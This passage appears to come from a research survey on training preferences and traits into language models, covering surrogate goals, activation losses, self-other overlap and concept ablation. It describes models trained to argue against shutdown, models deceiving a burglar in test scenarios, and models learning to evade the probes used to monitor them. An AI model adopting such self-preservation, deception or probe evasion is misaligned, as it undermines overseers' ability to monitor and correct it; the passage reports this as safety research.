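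The same problem affects the choice of κ. Buchanan and Foster trained three models towards β = 0.0001 with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the stability index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496. They explain that a larger κ makes the model more sensitive to the content of each option. Part of the fall is due to scaling, since multiplying every logit by four also multiplies any instability by four. But the instability still grows after conversion to utility, from about 0.10 to 0.28, so stronger preferences came with some real loss of stability.

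The invariance terms weren't needed to reach the target β, since earlier versions trained without them recovered 0.0001 and 0.0045 to four decimal places. The terms mainly improved stability. Without them, the stability index had been 0.355 for the lower target and 0.587 for the higher. The drawback was that, for the higher target, five of the 120 triples that could form a cycle now did. For the lower target, the new run also used a larger training set and a different κ, so the terms may not account for all of the improvement.

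It is much less clear how broadly the installed preference generalizes. The test portfolios were within the range of returns and risks used in training, and the questions were worded as they were in training. The untrained model's β varied greatly with how the question was presented. It was 0.0091 under the standard prompt, 0.0058 under a paraphrase, and 0.00015 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact layout. Changing the layout alone therefore brought β close to the lower target. When the model reasoned before answering, its β was 0.0050. Buchanan and Foster report these checks only for untrained models, so it is unknown whether the trained preference would persist under a paraphrase.

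They limit their claims to one-token answers about portfolios, and they report no tests of general capability, refusal or other preferences. A model trained to avoid financial risk might also have become more cautious when giving medical or career advice. Their results show that a developer can set this preference precisely, but they don't show whether the rest of the model changed.

### A preference that should matter only under threat

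Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, put far more effort into checking the rest of the model's behaviour, because the preference they trained in would be harmful if it spread. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that threats against the agent target something harmless instead.

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run part of his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless the agent withdraws from a local market. Bob can prepare for such a threat by giving his agent a preference against Alice burning $100 of her own money, exactly as strong as its preference against the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to make the agent withdraw, but if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses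 nothing.

This works only if burning the money costs Alice as much as the advertisements, and if she believes that the agent really cares. The strength of the preference has to be right as well. If the agent cares too little about burnt money, Alice has a reason to go back to the advertisements. If it cares too much, it gives in more often than it would have done. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore aimed for

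P(gives in to surrogate threat, after) = P(gives in to ordinary threat, before)

in every scenario, with no change to anything else. In particular, the agent shouldn't start campaigning against burning money when nobody is making a threat. That makes the target narrower than an ordinary preference, which would normally apply wherever its object comes up.

### Fine-tuning against prompting and translation

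Oesterheld and colleagues compared several ways of producing this behaviour. The simplest is a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one. A more elaborate method calls the model three times. In the first call, the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites any such message as the corresponding ordinary threat. In the third, it answers the rewritten message without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model just for the rewriting step.

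If detection and rewriting were perfect, the three-step method would always produce the right response. The model that answers receives only an ordinary threat, so the method doesn't change its preferences, and the surrogate goal is part of the system around the model.

End-to-end fine-tuning is the method that could put the preference into the weights. In the simplest version, the researchers recorded how a model reasoned and decided when it faced an ordinary threat, then trained it to produce the same text in reply to the matching surrogate threat. That text never mentions surrogate goals or burnt money, so they thought the mismatch might confuse the model, but the training worked surprisingly well. They also trained the model on ordinary threats, to keep its responses to them unchanged, and on pointless threats (such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas), which it should ignore.

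They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. There were three main versions of the training text:

- In version A, GPT-3.5 wrote the responses itself.
- In version B, GPT-4 wrote them.
- In version C, GPT-4 wrote them after reading an explanation of surrogate goals, so its replies to surrogate threats could discuss the goal.

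GPT-4 gives in to threats at different rates from GPT-3.5, which would have taught the wrong strength of preference. For versions B and C, the researchers therefore discarded responses until the proportions matched GPT-3.5's. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in to the ordinary threat twice in ten tries, they kept two responses that gave in for every eight that refused.

Oesterheld and colleagues' main measure is the mean squared difference between the two probabilities that should be equal. Sampling noise inflates estimates of this difference. Suppose a model gives in exactly half the time both before and after the intervention, and the researchers sample 20 responses each time. Chance alone makes the expected squared difference between the observed rates 0.25/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.025, about what a real difference of 16 percentage points would give without noise. They subtract an estimate of this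 noise, so a method that works well can have a slightly negative score.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. The order of the top two is less certain because their best results come from different models. GPT-3.5 was the only model fine-tuned, and on it the three-step method often failed because the model refused to rewrite the threat, leaving usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

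A further run fine-tuned the model on scenarios that differed from the test scenarios. Carrying out the threat would have been immoral in all 69 training scenarios and in none of the 32 test scenarios. GPT-4 generated the training text, as in version B. Oesterheld and colleagues draw no separate conclusion from this run when they discuss their results. The test was also fairly mild, because the surrogate threat was still to burn money, the scenarios came from the same source, and the model still had to choose between giving in and refusing. A harder test would train an agent on one surrogate threat and have it respond to a different one.

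### What changed outside surrogate threats

To see whether the new goal had spread to other situations, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, such as an art installation that burns banknotes. They measured how much the model's probability of preventing the burning changed. With the three-step method, the typical change was between 1% and 5%, depending on the model. With the simple prompt, it was a little over 5% when the model reasoned first and more than 10% when it didn't. With fine-tuning, it was about 9%.

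The 9% is probably not due to fine-tuning alone, because Oesterheld and colleagues obtained it with the simple prompt still in place. The measure also ignores direction, so an agent that had come to dislike burnt money in general and prevented it more often could score the same as one that had learned to see such scenes as harmless and prevented it less often. Reporting the average signed change would show whether a preference had spread or the model had just become less predictable.

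The other checks were more favourable. Fine-tuned models responded to ordinary threats much as before and generally didn't give in more often to pointless ones. The pointless threats should have revealed whether fine-tuning had taught the model to treat every threat alike, although the model had been trained to refuse similar ones. Fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores on MMLU, a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, or on the model's agreement with statements expressing various personality traits. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on the capability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up.

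None of these tests looked at activations, because fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface gives no access to them.

### Who writes the training text

Across their measures, Oesterheld and colleagues found that version A, in which GPT-3.5 learned from its own responses, did better than version B, in which it learned from GPT-4's. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of the writer more directly and found that it involves a trade-off. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example responses.)

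Two traits were trained into a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A model with the animal-welfare trait gives real weight to animal suffering when a question involves animals, and behaves normally when it doesn't. A model with the self-preservation trait argues for its continued operation when shutdown or replacement comes up, citing losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work. Both traits are closer to stated than to revealed preferences, because no test has the model choose between tasks.

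The animal-welfare data came from 500 questions on subjects such as food, pests and pets. GPT-4.1 wrote five answers to each, guided by a short statement of principles, and then rewrote each answer to make the moral reason more explicit. One rewritten answer recommends moving a harmless spider outside because it may have morally relevant experiences. A comparison version gives the same recommendation for reasons of tidiness and pest control. Models trained on answers with the moral reason showed more concern for animals on 200 new questions than models trained on the comparison version, and they answered coding and science questions normally. The self-preservation data followed a similar pattern and had 1,362 examples. To test that trait, another model acted as the user in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns, and a judge scored the transcripts from 1 to 10.

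To isolate the effect of which model does the rewriting, de la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B each rewrite the same first answers from GPT-4.1, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each set of rewrites. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger trait for both animal welfare and self-preservation. They also lowered accuracy more on GPQA, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. The untrained model answered about 73% to 74% correctly. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% with the animal-welfare trait and 68.9% with self-preservation. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5, it scored between 57.1% and 60.4%.

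Training on rewrites by a more capable model doesn't necessarily harm the trained model. After training on rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative, the small model scored 67.5% on GPQA, close to the 69.4% it scored after training on its own rewrites. Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites produced a weaker animal-welfare trait than GPT-4.1's (1.65 against 2.03 on a scale from 0 to 5), but about the same self-preservation score as the small model's own rewrites (7.6 against 7.7).

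GPQA scores were lower after training on texts that the model had initially assigned lower probability. This is plausible because unlikely tokens cause the largest weight changes during fine-tuning, but the pattern could have another cause, since the writers also differ in other ways. A related experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy on Qwen3-32B provides better evidence. When they left the 5% most surprising tokens out of the loss, the GPQA score after training rose from 48.0% to 63.3%, and the model largely kept the trained behaviour. The gain was smaller, from 50.5% to 56.6%, when training changed all the weights instead of using LoRA.

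GPQA may exaggerate how much general ability a model loses. In one run on Qwen3-32B, the trained model gave a readable final answer only 71% of the time, compared with 98% before training, so some of the lost marks came from unfinished answers. But it was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did finish. On a subset of MMLU, the two sources of text for the animal-welfare trait showed no clear difference, and on a set of mathematics problems both lowered scores by about the same amount. Whether this side effect is visible therefore depends on the exam. Gilg and colleagues tested their sadistic Qwen model only on MMLU and a school mathematics test, so they might have missed a loss of this kind.

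The trade-off is consistent with the surrogate-goal result, where a model's own text worked better on both counts, because the two projects had different aims. De la Fuente and Conmy counted a stronger trait as a better result, but a surrogate goal needs a particular strength, so overshooting is as much an error as undershooting. A model already gives in at the right rate in its own responses, while GPT-4's responses had to be filtered first.

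### Mixing in the model's own answers

De la Fuente and Conmy also found a way to reduce the trade-off. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, they trained the model on 9,963 Claude Opus responses written in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence that should make a model less self-interested. They then measured how often the model let someone die or leaked confidential data in test scenarios. Training cut the average of these two rates from above 40% to about 2%, but the model's GPQA score fell from 70% to 48%. When they mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions, the GPQA score was 68.7% and the average misbehaviour rate was 4%.

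The results depended on which model wrote the added answers and when they were added. When Sonnet answered the same ordinary instructions, the GPQA score stayed low, at 38.9%, compared with 71.7% when Qwen answered them. When the researchers added Qwen's answers only after the main training, the GPQA score recovered, but misbehaviour returned to roughly its original level.

Two finished models also lost some of their trained behaviour when they were trained further on harmless examples answered by Qwen. One had learned the philosophy only from example responses, and at its worst point it lost 88% of the improvement in behaviour. The other had first been trained on documents describing the philosophy, and it lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain. GPQA scores rose in both models while the trained behaviour faded, so a developer who tracked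 only that capability score would have seen an improvement.

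## Adding a loss on activations

Utility control and the portfolio training both compute their loss on the model's answers, without specifying which internal change should produce those answers. A developer can instead set target values for certain activations and penalise the model for the distance between its activations and those targets. This changes the representation directly, but only in the respects that the penalty measures.

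### Choosing what to move

The developer picks some layers and token positions, defines a target activation for each, and trains on

total loss = holding term + λ · average over layers ℓ and tokens t of ‖h(ℓ,t) − target(ℓ,t)‖²

The holding term preserves the rest of the model's behaviour. It can be an ordinary next-token loss, a penalty on changes to unrelated activations (as in utility control), or a comparison of the model's outputs with the original model's.

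*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a simple case, activation consistency training. Two prompts contain the same request, but one wraps it in text that tends to draw out a sycophantic or harmful answer. Training pulls the activation on the wrapped prompt towards the activation on the clean one. In early experiments, training at every token position led to divergent behaviour, so the final method applies the loss only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Copying clean activations into the wrapped run, without training, suggested that matching every layer reduces sycophancy more than matching one.

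*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the method as using a frozen copy of the starting model to produce the target. If the target could change during training, the distance could also shrink because the clean activation had moved towards the wrapped one. But a frozen target preserves whatever the model already does on the clean prompt, good or bad. The paper cites evidence that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

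The choice of layer also determines which weights can change. A loss on the activations at layer 19 produces no gradient for the weights in later layers. Unless another loss term trains those weights, they stay the same, although the later layers receive different input.

### What the weight trades off

Suppose a single activation a starts at 0 and the developer wants it at 1. The holding term is a², and the activation loss is (a − 1)². The total, a² + λ(a − 1)², is lowest at a = λ/(1 + λ). The activation reaches 0.2 with λ = 0.25, 0.5 with λ = 1, and 0.8 with λ = 4, where the holding term is 16 times as large as at 0.2. A real network is less constrained, because the two terms usually apply to different prompts and training may find weights that nearly satisfy both. This flexibility is useful, but it also means that the activation loss can be low without the broader change the developer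 hoped for.

Values of λ from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the units of the activation loss. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) scales the activation consistency loss by 0.0001, because activations can reach 100 to 300 or more and the squared distances would otherwise overflow. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), Wehner and Fritz penalised a probability, which can't exceed 1, and found that λ = 1 worked well.

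Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, shows what the holding term is for. He trained Llama-2-13b-chat, an older Meta model, so that its activations at layers 11 to 17 pointed along a direction for honesty, with the loss

(1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

which is 0 when h points along v and 1 when it points the opposite way. He added a next-token loss with a lower weight to stop the output from degenerating. Even so, he found it easy to push too hard and get gibberish.

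Ackerman also trained a comparison model on the next-token loss alone. Both this model and the one with the activation loss learned to answer true-or-false questions, but they differed on 20 open questions about morally awkward situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated the model with the activation loss more honest than the original in 65% of cases and less honest in 15%. It rated the comparison model more honest in 30% and less honest in 30%. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text stayed about the same for both, though the models with the activation loss seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. This is modest evidence that the effects of a loss on activations can carry over to new formats where those of a loss on answers don't. However, the test was small, and the two models also differed in which weights were trained.

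### Matching a difference in human preference

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an activation loss to train a model on people's preferences about which of two answers to a query is better. The method doesn't measure which tasks or outcomes the model itself would choose.

Liu and colleagues call their method representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF). It starts from LLaMA2-7B, already fine-tuned as an assistant, and a dataset that gives each query a preferred and a dispreferred response. A model without much alignment training may not clearly represent the difference between the two kinds of response, so they first teach the model that difference in one of two ways.

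The single-model variant, RAHF-SCIT, uses two instructions. One describes a good, respectful and honest assistant, and the other a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. Each response has a matching instruction, and training increases

P(response | matching instruction) / [P(response | matching instruction) + P(response | opposite instruction)]

If a preferred response is three times as likely under the good instruction as under the bad one, this ratio is 0.75. The other variant, RAHF-Dual, fine-tunes two models, one on the preferred responses and one on the dispreferred ones.

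Liu and colleagues then run the same query and response under both instructions (in RAHF-Dual, each through its own model) and record the activations at every token, in every second layer from 10 to 20. Because the text is identical, the tokens line up and the researchers can subtract:

v = h(good instruction) − h(bad instruction)

Unlike a steering vector, v has a different value for each token of each text. In the last stage, they train LoRA weights to minimise

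‖h(with LoRA) − (h(original) + α·v)‖

For example, suppose a token's original activation is (3, 4), the good instruction gives (3.3, 4.1) and the bad one gives (3.1, 4.2). Then v is (0.2, −0.1), and with the paper's value of α = 5, the target is (4, 3.5). Training therefore moves the activation toward a point that neither instruction produced, which differs from the original by five times the difference between the good and bad activations.

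The number α sets how far the target is from the original activation, while λ sets how strongly the loss pulls the model towards that target. RAHF has no separate holding term, but its target includes the original activation. Where the two instructions produce nearly the same activations, v is close to zero, so the loss pulls the model back towards its original activations.

### How it compares with direct preference optimisation

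The obvious alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same pairs but puts the loss on outputs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, measured against a frozen reference model. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and several standard exams. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges 805 answers against those of an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, it scores answers to 80 two-turn questions on a 10-point scale.

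| | Starting model | DPO | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | not reported | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| MT-Bench | not reported | 5.68 | 5.74 | 5.51 |
| Average of six exams | 54.9 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| GSM8K | 14.9 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Recognising harmful statements | not reported | 59.3% | 50.9% | 67.5% |

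Six volunteers also compared answers directly. They preferred RAHF-SCIT's answers in 41% of cases and DPO's in 21%, and called the rest ties. When they compared RAHF-Dual with DPO, they preferred RAHF-Dual in 35% of cases and DPO in 22%.

Overall, RAHF did as well as DPO or slightly better. Its lead on AlpacaEval is about twice the standard error of the difference, and DPO beat one of the two RAHF variants on MT-Bench. RAHF beat reinforcement learning by much more, but reinforcement learning scored only 44.7% on AlpacaEval, while plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses scored 73.5%, which suggests that the reinforcement learning run was poorly tuned.

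The result also depends heavily on α. With α = 1 or α = 10, both variants fell to between 67% and 74% on AlpacaEval, well below DPO. At α = 10, RAHF-Dual's GSM8K score also fell, from 15.2 to 9.3, but RAHF-SCIT's exam average rose slightly, to 57.7, while its AlpacaEval win rate dropped by 20 points. A developer who chose α by exam scores alone could therefore have ended up with a model that wrote much worse answers.

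The choice of layers mattered just as much. When Liu and colleagues moved the loss to layers 20 to 30, RAHF-SCIT's win rate fell to 76.3% and RAHF-Dual's to 26.9%. They suggest that differences between activations grow with depth, so the same α makes a larger disturbance. They also suggest that RAHF-Dual's two models represent the same text differently for reasons unrelated to preference, and subtracting one model's activations from the other's puts all of those differences into v.

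An earlier method uses a similar activation loss but takes its difference vector from a model that hasn't first learned the preference data. It scored 4.41 on MT-Bench, more than a point below either RAHF variant. A good deal of RAHF's benefit therefore comes from its first stage, ordinary training on responses. The activation loss then transfers what was learned in that stage to the final model.

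A model trained this way might also choose different tasks, but Liu and colleagues never offered it a choice between tasks. Their v captures how the model processes a text when it has to be good rather than bad, so it is closer to a trait direction than to a preference vector. The same loss could be used with a target built from fitted utilities, but success at writing preferred answers is little evidence of how well that would work.

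A colleague of theirs who didn't know the method installed the code and got almost identical results. That is a check on the code more than an independent replication. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, RAHF-Dual again beat DPO on AlpacaEval, 94.2% to 91.6%.

In a more recent successor, *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still focus on activations but drop the activation loss. They freeze all the original weights and train small add-ons that change the output of a few components inside the model. To find those components, they set one component's output to zero at a time and measure how much this raises or lowers the model's leaning towards the preferred behaviour. They train the add-ons with a DPO-style loss on responses. With between 256 and 16,384 trainable numbers, they reached results competitive with DPO on factual answering, sentiment and summarisation,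 though the two methods didn't use matched data or computing power. As with steering, whoever runs the model can switch the add-ons off.

Their maps also show that some components inside a model push towards the preferred behaviour and others push against it. DPO can weaken the opposing components without removing them, so a loss on responses can produce the preferred behaviour while some of the old tendency remains in the model.

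### Self-other overlap

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, use an activation loss to make models less deceptive. The idea comes from neuroscience, where some theories of empathy hold that people use partly the same neural patterns to represent themselves and others. They reason that a model might deceive a person less if it represented that person much as it represents itself.

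For language models, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who the prompt is about. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations:

loss = MSE(A_self, A_other)

Carauleanu and colleagues took the activations from the attention output of a single layer (layer 19 in Mistral-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-27B, 57 in CalmeRys-78B) and trained LoRA weights. Their loss has no term for preserving the model's other behavior. They relied on the single layer and the narrow prompts to limit the damage.

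The test puts the model in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and the other holds an expensive one that both the model and Bob want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and sending him to the cheap one counts as deception. These objects and rooms never appeared in training. The figures after training are averages over five training runs.

| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
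|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a prompt asking for honesty | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Seven reworded versions, before → after | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Treasure hunt, before → after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room, before → after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
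| MT-Bench, before → after | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |
| Says where Bob thinks the object is | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |

Training greatly reduced deception in the main scenario in all three models, whereas simply asking them to be honest did not. The effect was weakest in Mistral. Training barely reduced its deception in the treasure hunt, where the model and Bob look for the same prize, and left most of it in the escape room. Mistral was also still deceptive 37.5% of the time when the main scenario was reworded to change both Bob's name and the description of what he wanted. Gemma's results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points on the main test.

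Mistral's starting rate of deception depends on the set-up. Carauleanu and colleagues added an instruction to begin the answer with "I would" to get deception above chance. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall in deception from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model.

MT-Bench scores fell by 0.41 in Gemma and 0.46 in CalmeRys, two to three times the standard deviation between runs, so the loss of capability is small but probably real. The last row of the table shows that the models mostly still account for the possibility that Bob sees things differently from them, so training didn't simply merge the two characters.

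### What the lower deception rates mean

A less impressive explanation could also account for the language-model result. When a thief suggests a room to himself, the sensible answer is the room with the valuable object. Training the model to process Bob's case like its own could just teach it to name that room, which always counts as honest in these tests.

The sample answers do little to rule this out. After training, Mistral told Bob to go to the dining room, where the espresso machine was, and said that the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". The room is right, but the stated reason still describes a deception. The perspective test doesn't help either, because both of its rooms hold the valuable object. A scenario in which the honest answer is the room with the cheap object, for example because Bob is looking for the plastic fork, would separate the two explanations.

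The measured overlap fits the intended explanation in two models but only partly in the third. Carauleanu and colleagues compared the self and other activations across all the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. The difference fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, although deception had almost disappeared. They then looked at Gemma's attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. Checking there was reasonable because attention is closer to what the loss acted on, but choosing the measure after seeing the first result weakens the evidence.

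The second experiment used small agents trained by reinforcement learning, which move around a space with a real goal and a fake one. The blue agent knows which is which. The red agent doesn't, so it follows blue. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded blue for luring red to the fake goal, then added the overlap loss while keeping that reward in place:

loss = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(velocity now, velocity of the deceptive baseline)

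A_self comes from an observation made when red is out of range. A_other comes from the same observation with red's position added, as if red were nearby. The second term compares the agent's movement with that of the original deceptive agent on the same observation, to keep the agent competent and to stop training from pushing the overlap too far.

Over eight random seeds, the resulting agent moved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive than like the deceptive baseline. This is impressive because the agent was still rewarded for luring. The architecture may explain the result, since the agent's velocity depends only on its last hidden layer and the loss covers both hidden layers. If the first term reached zero, the agent would move identically whether or not red was nearby, so it couldn't lure red. It would then be honest because it ignored the other agent, which is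 quite different from empathy.

The researchers did not measure the model's preferences in either experiment. The language model may have stopped lying about the espresso machine while its preference for it stayed the same, and the blue agent's reward never changed. For the loss to change preferences, a model that represents Bob's outcomes like its own would also have to start valuing them like its own. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future work target preferences more directly by increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents the user's. Even then, the loss would make the two representations more alike without specifying which one should change.

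*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) says the approach is driven mainly by intuition and depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other. The second criticism has some merit, because prompts about "you" and "Bob" also differ in grammar and familiarity, and the loss shrinks those differences too. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a model may become incoherent only on the training pairs, and suggest rephrasing and translating the pairs. Kuhn and colleagues didn't test self-other overlap. Their alternative uses an agent's own learned behaviour as a template for recognising other agents, and they have tried it only in a small grid world.

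### Training against a measurement

Every method in this section could change a measurement of the preference without changing the preference itself. Suppose m is a quantity computed from the activations, such as a probe's reading or the distance between two vectors, and that m tracks a preference before training. The loss depends on m, not on the preference. Training can therefore lower the loss equally well by changing the preference, which changes m, or by changing only how the model encodes the preference, which also changes m. Because m tracked the preference under the old weights, it may no longer do so once training changes them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem is especially important for preferences because a model can carry the same preference signal in several directions.

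Fresh probes can help check whether a model has learned to evade the probe it was trained against. Wehner and Fritz did this for toxicity, fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments with and without a penalty on a fixed probe's estimate of toxicity at layer 20. After training, they tested that probe, other probes that had played no part in training, and new probes fitted to the changed model. They measured accuracy as the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes used in the penalty scored 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty, which suggests slight evasion. New probes scored 0.957 to 0.973, about as well as without the penalty.

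The measurement still worked, but the penalty hardly improved the behaviour. The share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 35% with the penalty. These figures come from a single run on 100 prompts, so the gap of three responses could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore more useful for learning how to check for evasion than for judging whether the loss works.

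A fresh probe can show that the information is still there, but not whether the model acts on it. It also needs labels that don't depend on the old probe. For toxicity, a separate classifier can label the text, but for preferences the labels have to come from new choices, which again raises the question of whether forced choices measure preference. If the new probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

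Behavioural tests are the more direct check because they don't depend on activations, but they only cover the situations someone thought to test. Had Carauleanu and colleagues tested only the burglar scenario and its reworded versions, Mistral would have looked almost as thoroughly changed as the larger models, and they would have missed that it changed less in the treasure hunt. Behaviour can also improve for an unintended reason, as the room-naming explanation illustrates.

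A third reply is to use a loss that covers more directions, layers or probes, so that the target is harder to satisfy by accident. RAHF already does some of this by specifying whole activation vectors at several layers rather than a single reading. But Wehner and Fritz saw no further drop in toxicity when they rotated through ten probes instead of using one. They point to work by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade ordinary linear probes, but not probes that use attention or take the maximum over tokens. The kind of probe may therefore matter more than the number.

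Wehner and Fritz got a better result by using the probe to choose training examples than by putting it in the loss. They had the model write five responses to each prompt, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic, and ran DPO on those pairs. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes still scored 0.926. When a text classifier picked the pairs instead, toxicity fell to 11%, but new probes scored only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz speculate that learning to distinguish responses ranked by the probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, whereas a penalty lets training change those features directly.

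A loss that covers more of the activation also changes or holds in place more unrelated computation. Matching the activations at every token position made activation consistency training diverge.

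## Controlling a trait direction during fine-tuning

Traits such as sycophancy are related to preferences, since a sycophantic model favours answers that please the user. But researchers usually measure a trait by having another model grade the model's ordinary responses, not by giving the model options to choose between. A lower sycophancy score is therefore at best indirect evidence about which tasks or outcomes a model would choose.

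Two methods for controlling traits keep the ordinary fine-tuning loss and alter the model's activations only during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes an unwanted direction from the activations, while preventative steering adds one. Both can leave the finished model with less of the trait, even though deleting a direction and adding it look like opposite interventions.

### Projecting a concept out

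*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) introduces concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. Its main test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A developer who has noticed the problem can add training examples of good answers, but CAFT is meant for cases where that isn't possible, so it leaves the training data unchanged.

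To find the directions, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model normally. They subtract the original model's activations from the copy's and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences vary most. Someone then reads the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction and picks the directions that seem to represent something unwanted. Some of the chosen directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. A second version of the method picks features from a sparse autoencoder instead. The texts come from the training data or from the fine-tuned copy's replies to generic prompts, so nobody has to know in advance which questions will draw out harmful answers.

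The researchers then fine-tune with the chosen directions projected out. If P is the matrix that removes them, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected activation, the projection does two things:

forward pass: h → Ph

backward pass: g → Pg

The forward pass is ordinary ablation. In the backward pass, with trait direction v = (1, 0) and gradient g = (2, −1), the earlier layers receive (0, −1), so the loss no longer pushes them to change the first coordinate. Weights that read the projected activation directly don't learn to use that coordinate either, because it is always zero during training. When the developer removes the projection, the coordinate comes back, but training has had little chance to attach the new behaviour to it.

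CAFT, using directions from principal component analysis, cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B. Both models could still write insecure code. Slowing learning would also reduce misalignment, so kh4dien and colleagues compared CAFT with training on fewer examples. Among models that wrote the same amount of insecure code, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned. Ablating random directions, or the top-ranked directions without interpreting them, worked less well than ablating the selected ones.

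The researchers also tested the method on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue matched the right answer in every training example but contradicted it in the test. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar and ignore the gender people associate with a profession. In some cases, the method raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Autoencoder features worked better than principal components on these tasks, whereas principal components had worked better for insecure code. The method failed on one task because its two question types, subject–verb agreement and pronouns, were so closely related that the researchers couldn't isolate features for either.

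CAFT therefore depends on someone recognising the right directions by hand, and on those directions containing all of the concept. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the subspace may be "leaky", so that the model learns to use the concept by another route. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in an image model trained to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. With LEACE applied at a middle layer throughout training, a newly fitted linear probe could barely detect the background there (0.59, where 0.5 is guessing). But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again two layers later, so later layers could still use that information.

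The same experiments suggest that a direction chosen before training can stop matching the concept it was chosen to represent. When Fel and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the background along one fixed direction, the model came to represent the background along a different direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%. CAFT may have the same problem because it also fixes its directions in advance, although these experiments used a penalty rather than a projection, and a background is simpler than a character trait.

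### Separating the forward effect from the gradient effect

Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced persona vectors and preventative steering, suggested that CAFT might work for some traits by steering towards them. In the model they studied, activations started with a negative component along the directions for evil and sycophancy. If that component is −2, setting it to zero has the same effect on the forward pass as adding 2 in the trait's direction.

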